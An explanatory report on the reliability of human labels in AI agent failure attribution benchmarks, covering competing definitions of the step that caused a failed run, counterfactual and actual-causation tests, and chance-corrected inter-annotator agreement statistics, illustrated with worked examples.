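# The reliability of human labels for blame in agent failure benchmarks

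## Failure attribution benchmarks and their human labels

Failure attribution is the task of identifying which step caused an AI agent's run to fail and, when several agents worked together, which agent was responsible. A failure attribution benchmark is a collection of records of failed runs with an answer key. Researchers score a method by the share of its answers that match the key. Human annotators write most of the keys by reading each record and marking the step they hold responsible. A run can have hundreds of steps and several mistakes, so two careful annotators may mark different steps. When they do, a method's score depends on whose label is used in the key.

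### Agents, trajectories and steps

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal in repeated steps. In each step, the model writes reasoning, calls a tool (such as a web search, terminal command or file edit), reads the result and decides what to do next. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide the work, each with its own instructions and tools. One may plan while another browses the web and a third writes code.

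A trajectory is the full ordered record of one run, and a step is a numbered entry in it. Datasets differ in how much activity one step covers. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) define a step as a thought, an action and the environment's resulting observation. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) keep events as the source systems logged them, and warn that average trajectory lengths from different datasets are not comparable measures of difficulty.

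An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. The effects of a bad early decision may appear only many steps later. In one LongRCA Bench run, an agent in a travel-planning system recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered the whole two-night stay. Later checks kept the wrong figure, including one that corrected an unrelated sum in the food and activity budget.

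The consequences of a mistake can also be much easier to notice than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page. In later steps, the agent tried to recover but went off course again. Anyone skimming that record for problems will notice the failed attempts to recover before the wrong click.

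Developers care where a failure originated because the repair depends on it. *CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents in production, explains that if developers retrain the model when a tool was broken, they teach the model to work around the broken tool. The CARE procedure therefore assigns responsibility before any training. Where feasible, it replays the case while varying the model, the written instructions and the tools independently, and it keeps a "multi-cause or unknown" label for cases where no single cause emerges. Most benchmarks lack that label and blame a single step for each failed run.

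Human step labels can be used for more than repair. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on such labels and used it to choose among several attempts by an agent at the same task. Success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

### Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for failure attribution. Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems on real-world questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two existing test sets for AI assistants.

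In the dataset, 126 of the failures come from teams of agents that an algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled afresh for each question, and these runs average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and average about 52 steps. Each run's label contains the responsible agent, the step, and an explanation in plain language. Three experts wrote the labels and settled their differences by discussion. Marking a step is a fairly strong claim, because the step must be the earliest decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success.

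Zhang, Yin and colleagues score a method in three ways:

- Agent accuracy is the share of runs on which the method returns the same agent as the label.
- Exact-step accuracy is the share on which it returns exactly the labelled step.
- Accuracy within a tolerance of *k* is the share on which the returned step lies at most *k* steps from the labelled one. With *k* = 0 it is exact-step accuracy.

Agent accuracy is a coarser measure than step accuracy. An agent may take many turns in a run, so a wrong step can still belong to the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes. The two scores can differ widely. When Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 each complete Magentic-One record in a single prompt, it returned the right agent in 62.1% of runs and the right step in 3.4% (2 of 58).

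Accepting near misses also makes a method look better. On the Magentic-One runs, the single-prompt approach with the older model GPT-4o found the exact step 4.4% of the time and came within five steps 43.1% of the time. But a window of five steps on either side covers eleven steps, about a fifth of an average run. It would cover nearly all of a short run, so Zhang, Yin and colleagues left the short runs out of that test.

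The 2025 results made the task look very hard. The headline accuracies, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, came from different methods. When GPT-4o was shown the whole record at once, it scored 53.5% on agents but only 8.7% on steps. When it was shown the record one step at a time, stopping at the first step it judged mistaken, it scored 14.2% on steps but only 32.1% on agents. All these figures are averages over four settings: short and long runs, each with and without the correct answer to the task in the prompt. Random guessing averages 11.6% on steps across the same settings, so the best method beat it by less than three percentage points, and the whole-record prompt did worse. Models built for extended reasoning did not reliably solve the problem. On the long runs, OpenAI's o1 reached 13.8% at best and DeepSeek R1 6.9%.

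### Scores in late 2026

Step accuracy on Who&When has since more than doubled. Luo and colleagues report 46.7% on steps and 66.3% on agents for their method with GLM-5.3-Flash, and 46.2% and 69.6% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. They supplied the correct task answers and pooled all 184 runs, so the short runs determine about two-thirds of each score. The best 2025 prompt, also given the answers, gets about 20% of steps right when its results are pooled the same way.

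The gains on long runs came from methods that guide the model's reasoning or reorganise the record before the model reads it, rather than from newer models alone. Given the whole record of a long run and a plain prompt, GPT-4o named the labelled step 5.3% of the time in 2025, and Sonnet 5.5 did so 3.4% of the time in Luo and colleagues' rerun. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method with five 2026 models. Exact-step accuracy ranged from 39.7% to 51.6% on the short runs and from 22.4% to 31.0% on the long ones. Kimi-K3 came last on the short runs and first on the long ones, and Jiang and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its score. The best and worst models on the long runs differed by only five runs out of 58, so Who&When may be too small to show such a link.

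Two larger benchmarks from 2026 help with that. LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 failed runs on software, terminal, travel-planning, service and website tasks. In half of them, the agents continued for at least 48 steps after the labelled step. Traverse, by Rahman and colleagues, covers software engineering, computer use and science. Its labels mark the first mistake in a run, which is a slightly different target, and its judges must also decide whether the run contains a mistake.

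| Benchmark | Failed runs | Mean steps per run | Highest exact-step accuracy | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated teams | 126 | 9 | 54.8% | Luo and colleagues |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 58 | 52 | 36.2% | Luo and colleagues |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156 | 24.1% | Zhang, Feng and colleagues |
| Traverse, software engineering | 306 | 28 | 26.8% | Rahman and colleagues |
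| Traverse, computer use | 541 | 33 | 32.3% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Traverse, science | 38 | 10 | 63.2% | Rahman and colleagues |

The Traverse rows show the best score among six general-purpose models used as judges. The mean lengths in those rows include successful runs. The LongRCA score comes from a method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues designed for the benchmark; the best of the five earlier methods they tried reached 13.2%. Luo and colleagues later got 23.6% with a different method and model. On a fixed subset of 200 LongRCA runs, stronger models raise the score somewhat, to 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3.

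Claude Opus 4.6 found the first mistake in only 7.2% of the failed software-engineering runs in Traverse, partly because it judged about two-thirds of those runs to be free of mistakes. Accuracy at naming the responsible agent needs a baseline for comparison. The best method on LongRCA named the responsible role in 51.1% of runs, but always answering with the most common role for each type of task would have scored 40.3%.

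Scores appear to be much higher when researchers planted the errors. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple text-based ranker separately on several benchmarks. The ranker found the exact step where the error occurred in 90.9% of runs from Who&When Pro, which uses deliberately injected errors, and in 27.1% of runs from TraceElephant, whose failures arose naturally.

The whole difference can't safely be attributed to messy human labels, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways. Who&When Pro runs average about 6 records each, compared with 27 steps in TraceElephant, and the ranker had thousands of them to learn from, compared with 218 for TraceElephant. Length can't fully explain the difference either, since the same ranker got only 37.5% on the short natural failures of the original Who&When. Injection may also leave a detectable trace. When Duan and colleagues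 masked the content words in the Who&When Pro records, the ranker still found the step 86.8% of the time, so it evidently needed little understanding of what had gone wrong.

### What a low score can mean

A method that scores 24.1% on LongRCA Bench disagrees with the benchmark's labels on about three runs in four. We can't tell why from the score alone. The method may have misread the run, the annotator may have misread it (for instance, by missing that a later step repaired the mistake), or the run may have more than one defensible answer.

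The travel-planning run is a good example of the last kind. The answer key gives step 73, but steps 73 to 77 are all part of one output, in which the agent recorded several properties and misread the price in the same way each time. The property that ended up in the itinerary came from step 74. A reader could argue for 73, because the misreading starts there, or for 74, because that entry put the wrong total into the plan. A reader might also say that the five entries are one mistake, numbered separately only because of how the run was logged. Exact-step accuracy counts an answer of 74 as wrong, the same as an answer of 3.

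The early evidence is mixed on how much of the shortfall comes from the human labels. When two people independently labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step in only about 40% of pairs, so the 24.1% result is hard to blame on the method alone. But Rahman and colleagues report substantial agreement between their annotators, and still no judge located the first mistake in more than a third of the failed runs in software engineering or computer use. Injecting errors doesn't entirely remove the ambiguity either. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers.

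Labels are reliable to the extent that independent annotators, or the same annotators on a second attempt, give the same label, and valid to the extent that they identify the cause of the failure. Annotators can agree on the wrong cause, so high reliability doesn't guarantee validity.

Suppose that in the run with the wrong click at step 12, the first visible error message appears at step 15. Ten annotators who all habitually mark the first visible error will choose step 15, so their labels will be perfectly reliable. But the browser is already on the wrong page by then, so step 15 is a symptom and the labels are invalid as labels for the cause. Further agreement would not reveal this. Someone would have to correct the labelled step and run the agent again to see whether it succeeds. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not done this for the steps their own method returns.

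Suppose instead that the ten annotators chose six different steps between them. If a single step caused the failure, at least five annotators chose the wrong one, whichever step it was. Low agreement is therefore evidence against the labels even when nobody knows the true cause, but high agreement does not show that the annotators have found it.

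## What counts as the step that caused a failure

Benchmark designers have defined the step that caused a failure in different ways. Some ask annotators for the earliest mistake, some for the earliest mistake that nobody repaired, and some for the point where success became impossible. These can be three different steps in a long run, so two annotators who follow different definitions can mark different steps even when they agree about everything that happened.

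### The definitions

The target in Who&When is the earliest decisive error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write Z(τ) = 1 if a trajectory τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. They then imagine an altered run. Take a mistake that agent *i* made at step *t*, replace it with a correct action, leave everything before step *t* unchanged, and adjust the actions after it "to ensure correctness". Call the result τ′. The mistake is decisive if the alteration turns failure into success:

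Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0; otherwise Δ(*i*, *t*) = 0.

When several mistakes pass this test, the label goes to the earliest.

The annotators' written guideline differs from the formula. Annotators first chose a single responsible agent and, if several agents had made mistakes, took the one with the most serious mistake. They then chose one of that agent's steps. They could therefore pass over an early, mild mistake by one agent and label a later, more serious one by another, which the formula does not allow. Under the guideline, they also had to name an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake. The prompt for the language models uses a third wording, under which the models look for the step at which the responsible agent first made a mistake.

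In LongRCA Bench, Zhang, Feng and colleagues label the earliest recorded step that introduces a decisive error, provided that the error is relevant to the failure and remains unrepaired at the end. Later steps that only carry out, pass on or expose the error don't count. If a verifier misses the error, annotators may mention that in their explanation, but the label stays on the step that introduced it. Annotators label the responsible role separately, and it may differ from the name logged at that step. In one software-repair run, the log lists step 133 under a computer terminal that was only relaying another agent's completion report, and the annotators blamed that agent.

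In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every failure in a run and then choose the critical one, defined as the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. Elsewhere they call it the first "unrecoverable" failure, which means something different, because an agent can fail to recover from an error it could easily have fixed. Annotators can see from the record whether the agent recovered, but not whether it could have.

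For Traverse, Rahman and colleagues call a step an error if it meets three conditions:

- It is a decision that changes the state of the task, not a passive look at the environment.
- It is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, without hindsight.
- It sends the task away from any path that could still solve it.

The label is the first such step. The third condition presumably means that the agent has left the paths that lead to a solution, though it may still return to one. Taken literally, the condition would mean that no remaining path could solve the task, so no agent could ever recover from an error. But Rahman and colleagues allow for later steps that offset an error, and they report that agents recovered from their first mistake in 30.5% of runs.

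TraceElephant's labels are meant to mark the step at which failure becomes certain. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) formally define this as the earliest step *t* after which every feasible continuation of the run ends in failure. In prose, they add a rule about agents' roles. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier, whose job is to catch such errors, lets it through two steps later, they blame the verifier's step, on the grounds that the run was recoverable until then.

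Others have given up on finding a single step. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) mark three time points in each failed run of a command-line coding agent:

- The decisive error determines the eventual failure. Annotators identify it in hindsight, and it need not be the first error.
- Lock-in is the point after which the annotators see no successful recovery. Zhao and colleagues are careful to say that they don't know recovery was impossible, only that they did not observe it.
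- The first visible sign is the first observable evidence that something has gone wrong.

In their worked illustration, the error occurs at step 4, lock-in at step 7 and the visible sign at step 14. The agent has three steps to fix the error, and the failure then stays hidden for seven more. The visible sign can also come before lock-in, if the agent sees an error message but fails to fix the problem.

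*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and replaces the single label with a set of plausible steps, each with a reason.

### One run, several correct answers

These definitions can differ widely. In a hypothetical run, a user asks a team of agents to book a two-night hotel stay for no more than $400 in total.

1. The planner asks the hotel agent to find a room.
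2. The hotel agent opens a listing that says "$300 per night" and records "$300 for the stay".
3. It recommends the room.
4. The planner adds the room to the itinerary.
5. The planner sends the itinerary to the verifier.
6. The verifier, whose instructions include checking prices against the listings, approves the itinerary without opening the listing.
7. The planner tells the booking agent to go ahead.
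8. The booking agent makes a non-refundable booking without first asking for the total.
9. The confirmation arrives, showing a charge of $600.
10. The planner reports to the user, and the run counts as a failure.

| Rule | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, formula | 2 | Earliest mistake whose correction leads to success |
| Who&When, annotators' guideline | 2, 6 or 8 | Depends on which agent's mistake seems most serious |
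| LongRCA Bench | 2 | The error starts here and nobody repairs it |
| AgentRx | 2 | Earliest failure without a recovery |
| Traverse | 2 | The listing stated the nightly price, so the agent had the evidence |
| TraceElephant, prose rule | 6 | The verifier had the job of catching the error |
| TraceElephant, formal definition | 8 | Until the booking, some continuation could still succeed |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2, 8 and 9 | Decisive error, lock-in and first visible sign |

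An annotator who follows LongRCA's rules must answer step 2, and one who follows TraceElephant's prose rule must answer step 6. They would also name different agents. Neither has misread the run, and discussing it further would not resolve their disagreement. A method that followed LongRCA's rules perfectly would score zero on runs like this if the answer key followed TraceElephant's.

TraceElephant's prose rule and its formal definition also disagree with each other. After the verifier missed the error at step 6, the planner could still have checked the listing at step 7, or the booking agent could have asked for the total at step 8, so failure was not inevitable at step 6. The two rules agree only when no agent after the verifier could have caught the error.

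A more general problem with the formal definition is that agents choose their actions partly at random, so an agent could in principle notice an old mistake at almost any later step. Only an irreversible action, or running out of steps, rules out every successful continuation. The booking run contains an irreversible action, but 176 of TraceElephant's 220 failed runs come from GAIA and AssistantBench, where the task is usually to find the answer to a question. An agent can normally revise its answer until it submits it, so failure should tend to become strictly inevitable only late in the run. Yet Chen and colleagues report that the labelled steps in Magentic-One runs are heavily concentrated near the start. Their annotators evidently used a looser definition.

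The lock-in step is also debatable. The table places it at the booking because the money has been spent by then. But nobody in this run tried to correct the price, so an annotator looking for the point after which no recovery occurred could defend step 2. Lock-in is easier to place in the illustration by Zhao and colleagues because the agent tries to recover for a few steps.

I chose an example in which the definitions pick out different steps, but the differences often won't be so clear. If an agent's only mistake is to add two numbers wrongly in its final answer, that mistake is also the point of no return. In practice, though, the points tend to differ. Across 1,184 failed runs, Zhao and colleagues found that half had reached their decisive error by step 7, lock-in by about step 12 and the first visible sign by about step 16.

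A real run also received two conflicting labels. A Magentic-One team had to download and search a PDF document, but its web-browsing agent could not access it. In Who&When, that failure, at step 3, is labelled as the cause. Barke and colleagues relabelled the run and chose step 33. They point out that the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, detected the problem and gave the task to a file-handling agent. That agent saved the file in one place and later tried to read it from an invented location, and the run never recovered.

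Barke and colleagues present this as a case where the Who&When label misses the cause, and by their definition it does. But step 3 passes the Who&When test, because the run would have succeeded if the browsing agent had retrieved the document at that step and the team had then acted correctly. The two labels are thirty steps apart and name different agents, but each is defensible under its own definition.

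Working backwards from the failure doesn't settle which step caused it either. In *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), annotators started from the failing test and repeatedly asked which earlier decision had led to the current problem. They stopped when the preceding steps contained no error, or when the cause lay outside the agent's earlier decisions. In the hotel run, this leads from the charge at step 9 back through the booking to the misread price at step 2. Annotators who follow this procedure are less likely to stop at a symptom, but they still have to decide where to stop. A TraceElephant annotator following the same chain would stop at the verifier.

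### How the earliest decisive error becomes the first mistake

The clause about later actions undermines the Who&When formula as a causal test, even though the formula is based on what would have happened if one mistake had not occurred.

Suppose that a task is solvable and that any run in which every action is correct will solve it. Let the first mistake in a failed run be at step *m*. To test whether this mistake is decisive, we replace it with a correct action and adjust all the later actions so that they are correct too. The altered run contains no mistakes, so it succeeds, and the mistake at *m* is decisive. Since no earlier step is a mistake, the earliest decisive error is always the first mistake, whatever effect it had.

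Even a harmless slip can count as a decisive error under the formula. Suppose that at step 1 of the hotel run the planner also misspells the user's name in a private note that no other agent reads. If we correct the spelling and every later action, the hotel agent records the right price and the booking succeeds. By the formula, the misspelling is therefore the earliest decisive error and the cause of the $600 booking.

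Under this reading, every mistake the agent makes while the task can still be solved is decisive. In the original run, these mistakes are steps 2, 6 and 8. Step 2 is the first mistake, as in Traverse, and step 8 is the moment when failure becomes inevitable, as in TraceElephant's formal definition. All three pass the counterfactual test, and only the instruction to take the earliest one singles out step 2.

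Zhang, Yin and colleagues can't have intended this, because they also write that not every mistake in a failed run leads to failure. A more charitable reading of their clause is that later actions change only where they depended on the corrected one. Fixing the misspelling would then leave the hotel agent's error in place, and the run would still fail. But annotators would have to decide which later errors resulted from the first and which were independent. The formula includes no rule for this, and annotators reading a long log may well disagree.

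Later papers have changed the definition. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses the earliest step whose correction alone turns failure into success, and assumes an oracle that supplies the ideal action. In *ReCast* (2026), the system itself continues from the corrected step, and its later mistakes are left uncorrected. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* defines the decisive error as the earliest step that introduces the error responsible for the failure, with no counterfactual test. This avoids the collapse but does not specify what makes an error responsible.

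Letting the system continue on its own is an improvement, but the result then depends partly on luck. If the misspelling at step 1 is corrected and the agents run again, the hotel agent gets another chance to read the price. If it reads the price correctly this time, the misspelling appears to have caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) identifies this as a general problem, because re-running from an early, irrelevant step also re-runs the step that matters.

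The problem gets worse if one success is enough. The responsibility score in *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements leads to success when the later steps are run again. Suppose the hotel agent misreads the price 70% of the time and nothing else affects the outcome. With five replacements of the harmless note, each followed by a separate re-run, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

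To fix this, Shah takes the latest step at which deciding again still has a detectable effect on the outcome. This rules out the harmless slip, but it also moves the answer from the origin of the failure towards the last chance to prevent it. In the hotel run, it would tend to select the verifier or the booking agent rather than the agent that misread the price. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, instead look for the largest drop in prefix value, the probability that the same agent succeeds if restarted from a given point.

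### Causing a failure and being to blame for it

Much of the disagreement between the definitions comes from combining two questions: whether the run would have succeeded if a step had gone differently, and whether the agent should have acted differently.

The verifier could have saved the hotel run by opening the listing at step 6, but the planner could also have saved it by opening the listing at step 4, 5 or 7. These omissions had the same effect on the outcome. We single out the verifier because checking prices was its job. In this respect, TraceElephant's prose rule is a rule about blame, even though Chen and colleagues present it as part of a definition of when failure became inevitable.

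An agent can also cause a failure without being at fault. Traverse excludes such cases by judging each decision on the evidence available at the time and never treating the environment's response as an error. AgentRx includes them because it counts any point at which the agent makes no progress towards a correct outcome. In 20.5% of its Magentic-One runs, the critical failure is labelled as a valid plan blocked by a safety policy or a website's access restrictions. An annotator following Traverse's rules would have to look for another step in those runs or conclude that the agent made no mistake.

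In a travel-planning run in LongRCA Bench, an agent took nightly prices for two-night totals. TravelPlanner, the test set the task came from, defines its prices as nightly rates, but the search result the agent saw did not state the unit. Zhang, Feng and colleagues used the pricing rule when they diagnosed the run afterwards, and by their definition the misreading is the root of the failure. Under Traverse's rules, the annotator would first need to know whether the agent could have learned that the prices were nightly. If it could not, the misreading would be a cause of the failure but not a mistake.

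An agent can also be at fault without causing a failure. If the hotel agent had recorded the price correctly, the verifier would have been just as careless not to check it, but the omission would have made no difference.

Developers need answers to both questions, and a single label cannot always provide them. A developer deciding which change would have saved the run needs to know what caused the failure, including blameless causes such as a missing unit in a search result. To decide which agent needs better training, a developer has to know which one acted badly on the information it had.

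### Two errors and two agents

Philosophers and computer scientists study actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. The simplest test is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause. This test fails when there are two causes and either would have been enough on its own.

In a simpler version of the hotel task, there is no verifier and the booking is automatic. The hotel agent misreads the price at step 2 and enters the wrong weekend at step 3. Correcting only the price produces an affordable room on the wrong dates, while correcting only the dates produces a room that costs too much. No single correction makes the run succeed with everything else unchanged, so neither error passes the simple test. Under the definition in *Who Broke the System?*, the set of candidate steps is empty and the run has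 no decisive step.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of cause that can handle this. *AUDITA* (2026), which concerns harmful outcomes in multi-agent systems, gives a modified form of it. A set of events is a cause if changing those events would have prevented the outcome while some other set of events, possibly empty, stayed as it actually was. The set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets this condition. In the two-error run, changing both the price and the dates prevents the failure, but changing only one does not, so the two errors together are the cause.

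The definition also rules out the misspelled note as a cause, because changing the note has no effect on the booking, whichever other events stay the same. The test never makes the hotel agent's later action correct just because an earlier one was corrected, which was the error in the Who&When formula.

Hana Chockler and Halpern added degrees of responsibility. An event's degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that event alone makes the difference between success and failure. In the two-error run, correcting the price helps only if the dates are also corrected, so *k* = 1 and the price error has a degree of 1/2. The date error has the same degree, but rules that take the earliest unrepaired error select step 2. An annotator who marked step 3 would be scored as wrong, even though their causal judgement was no worse.

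A degree is not a share of the blame, as *AUDITA* also points out, so the degrees need not add up to one. In the original ten-step run, reading the price correctly, checking the listing or asking for the total before booking would each have been enough to save the run, if the agents had then acted on what they learned. So *k* = 0 for steps 2, 6 and 8, which gives each step a degree of 1 and a total of 3.

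Shah divides the blame among steps using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the difference each step makes across the possible combinations of the other steps. If a failure occurs only when two errors are both present, each error gets half the blame. In a synthetic test of this kind, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and about zero to a third, irrelevant step.

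Dividing blame into shares loses a distinction that matters for repair, which is whether fixing one error would have been enough to prevent the failure. When a run contains two errors, the Shapley value gives each one half, whether both were needed for the failure or either was sufficient by itself. The Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility is 1 for each error if both were needed, because fixing either would have prevented the failure, and 1/2 for each if either was sufficient, because someone would have had to fix both.

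A different difficulty arises when one agent gives a wrong instruction and another carries it out. Suppose the user asks for a room on Thursday, the planner tells the booking agent to reserve Friday, and the booking agent does so. The task would have succeeded if the planner had said Thursday, or if the booking agent had reserved Thursday despite the instruction. Both actions are causes with a degree of responsibility of 1, so the theory of actual causation gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

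LongRCA Bench uses a rule to decide whether to blame an instruction or the step that carries it out. The label goes to the instruction if it already contains the decisive error and the recipient follows it without repairing that error. The label goes to the recipient's step if the recipient departs from the instruction or adds a new error. In one software-repair run, the instruction at step 27 was to create a new parser, a component that interprets a program's output, but it did not include connecting the parser to the function that needed it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues place the root cause at that instruction.

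This convention is reasonable, and it directs a developer to earlier steps, but careful annotators might adopt a different one. If the booking agent saw only "reserve Friday", it had no reason to object, and blaming the planner seems right. If it also saw the user's original request, it ignored evidence of a conflict, and an annotator following the Who&When guideline might judge its mistake more serious than the planner's. If the booking agent's job included checking instructions against the request, TraceElephant's prose rule would put the label on its step.

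So the annotator needs to know what the second agent saw, which may not be in the log. Who&When records the agents' outputs but not the full inputs to each decision. Chen and colleagues examined its 184 runs and concluded that the logs were not enough for developers to reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of them. For one run, they restored the missing inputs by rerunning the original system, which removed most of the ambiguity.

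## How agreement between annotators is measured

Benchmark papers usually report agreement between annotators as a single number. That number depends on what the researchers count as agreement and how often they expect annotators to agree by chance. Both choices are harder for step labels than for most other labels, and they can make agreement on the same set of labels look poor or fairly good.

### Raw agreement and corrections for chance

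Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo independently read four failed runs and each mark one step per run.

| Run | Steps in the run | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| R | 20 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| S | 100 | 70 | 70 | 20 |

Raw agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same label. For step labels, this is the exact agreement. Ada and Ben match on three of the four runs, Ben and Cleo on two, and Ada and Cleo on one, so the average raw agreement is 50%.

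This figure is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies, because people who guess will agree more often when they have fewer options. In a 2008 survey, Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the simplest case: two people choosing at random between two categories agree half the time, and with three categories they agree a third of the time. The usual remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance and rescale what is left:

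κ = (*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Here *O* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value. The well-known statistics differ mainly in how they estimate *E*.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, compares two annotators. Its *E* is the rate at which they would match if each used every label as often as they actually did, but ignored the item being labeled. To calculate *E*, we multiply the share of Ada's labels in each category by the share of Ben's and add up the products. Ada used the label "3" for half of her runs and Ben for a quarter of his, which contributes 1/8. The labels "6" and "70" contribute 1/16 each. So *E* = 1/4, and since Ada and Ben agree on three runs out of four, κ = (3/4 − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4) = 0.67.

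Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, handles more than two annotators by pooling everyone's labels before estimating *E*. Among the twelve labels in the table, "3" appears four times, "4", "6" and "70" twice each, and "7" and "20" once each. This gives *E* = (16 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 144 = 0.21, and κ = (0.50 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.37. The drop from 0.67 comes mostly from including Cleo, who disagrees with the others more often.

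Artstein and Poesio trace Fleiss' kappa to Scott's pi, an older statistic that also pools the labels. Despite the shared name, it isn't a generalisation of Cohen's kappa. They recommend pooling when the aim is to learn whether other annotators would produce the same labels, because annotators' personal leanings then count as unreliability. Whether the labels are pooled matters less as the number of annotators grows, and in one of their studies, with 18 annotators, it made almost no difference.

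Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two labels in the dataset. If we count two labels as either the same or different, *D*ₒ in the table is 0.50. Of the 66 pairs among the twelve labels, 57 differ, so *D*ₑ = 0.86 and α = 0.42. This is a little higher than Fleiss' kappa because alpha corrects for small samples, and the two converge as the number of labels grows.

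Alpha is practical for expensive annotation because it allows any number of annotators and doesn't require all of them to label every item. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which 7 of 48 possible labels are missing. The calculation leaves out any item that only one person labelled, because there is no second label to compare with the first.

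### Step 3 of one run is not step 3 of another

Researchers developed these statistics for labels that mean the same thing on every item. Fleiss illustrated his kappa with data in which six raters diagnosed each of 30 psychiatric patients, according to the documentation for the R Project's *diagnoses* dataset. The categories were depression, personality disorder, schizophrenia, neurosis and "other", and each meant the same thing for every patient.

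A step number identifies a step only within its own run. Step 3 might be a web search in run P and a file edit in run R, but the calculations above treated Ada's two 3s as a single category that she tended to choose. If the log of run R had started with one extra entry, Ada's label would have been 4 and Ben's 5. Cohen's kappa for the two of them would then have risen from 0.67 to 0.69, even though each would still have blamed the same step.

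The more serious problem in a large dataset is that *E* is too small for short runs. When annotators label hundreds of runs of very different lengths, their step numbers are spread over a wide range, so any particular number is rare in the pool. *E* is then close to zero, and kappa is close to raw agreement. An *E* near zero may be reasonable for a run with 150 steps, but it's too low for a run with eight, where two people guessing at random would agree one time in eight.

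So chance agreement should be worked out separately for each trajectory. The simplest assumption is that a guesser is equally likely to choose any of the run's *T* steps, which makes *E* = 1/*T*:

κ = (*O* − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

In a run of 150 steps, chance agreement is 0.7%, so raw agreement of 40% gives a corrected score of 0.396. In a run of eight steps, chance agreement is 12.5%, and the same 40% gives 0.31. Chance agreement averages 7.75% over the four runs in the table, so the corrected score for all three annotators is (0.50 − 0.0775) / (1 − 0.0775) = 0.46.

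Linguists met a similar problem when they asked people to mark which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, because every word has its own list of senses. Artstein and Poesio describe a French study by Jean Véronis in which average agreement, measured with a weighted version of kappa, was between 0.41 and 0.46 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For individual words, it ranged from 0.007 for the adjective *correct* to 0.92 for the noun *détention*. An overall average would have hidden that range, and an average over short and long agent runs could hide similar differences.

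But the solution for word senses doesn't completely work for failed runs. Researchers can estimate chance agreement for a word by counting how often annotators choose each of its senses across many sentences, but a failed run occurs only once. If we compute alpha for run Q alone, the expected disagreement comes from the same three labels as the observed disagreement, so the two are equal and alpha is 0. The same happens for every run on which the annotators disagree, and for a unanimous run the formula divides zero by zero. We therefore can't estimate chance agreement from a run's own labels, and someone has to assume a figure.

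### Chance when choices cluster

Artstein and Poesio criticize the assumption that every step is equally probable. The version of kappa that makes this assumption is called S, and they repeat an old objection that a researcher can raise the score by adding categories nobody would choose.

Splitting an agent log into more entries can unintentionally raise the chance-corrected agreement score. For example, one team might log a run as eight steps, each containing a thought, an action and a result, while another logs the same run as 24 separate entries. If annotators only ever blame actions, they will agree equally often in both formats. But the calculated chance agreement, which assumes annotators are equally likely to choose any entry, falls from 12.5% to 4.2%, so the corrected score for 40% raw agreement rises from 0.31 to 0.37.

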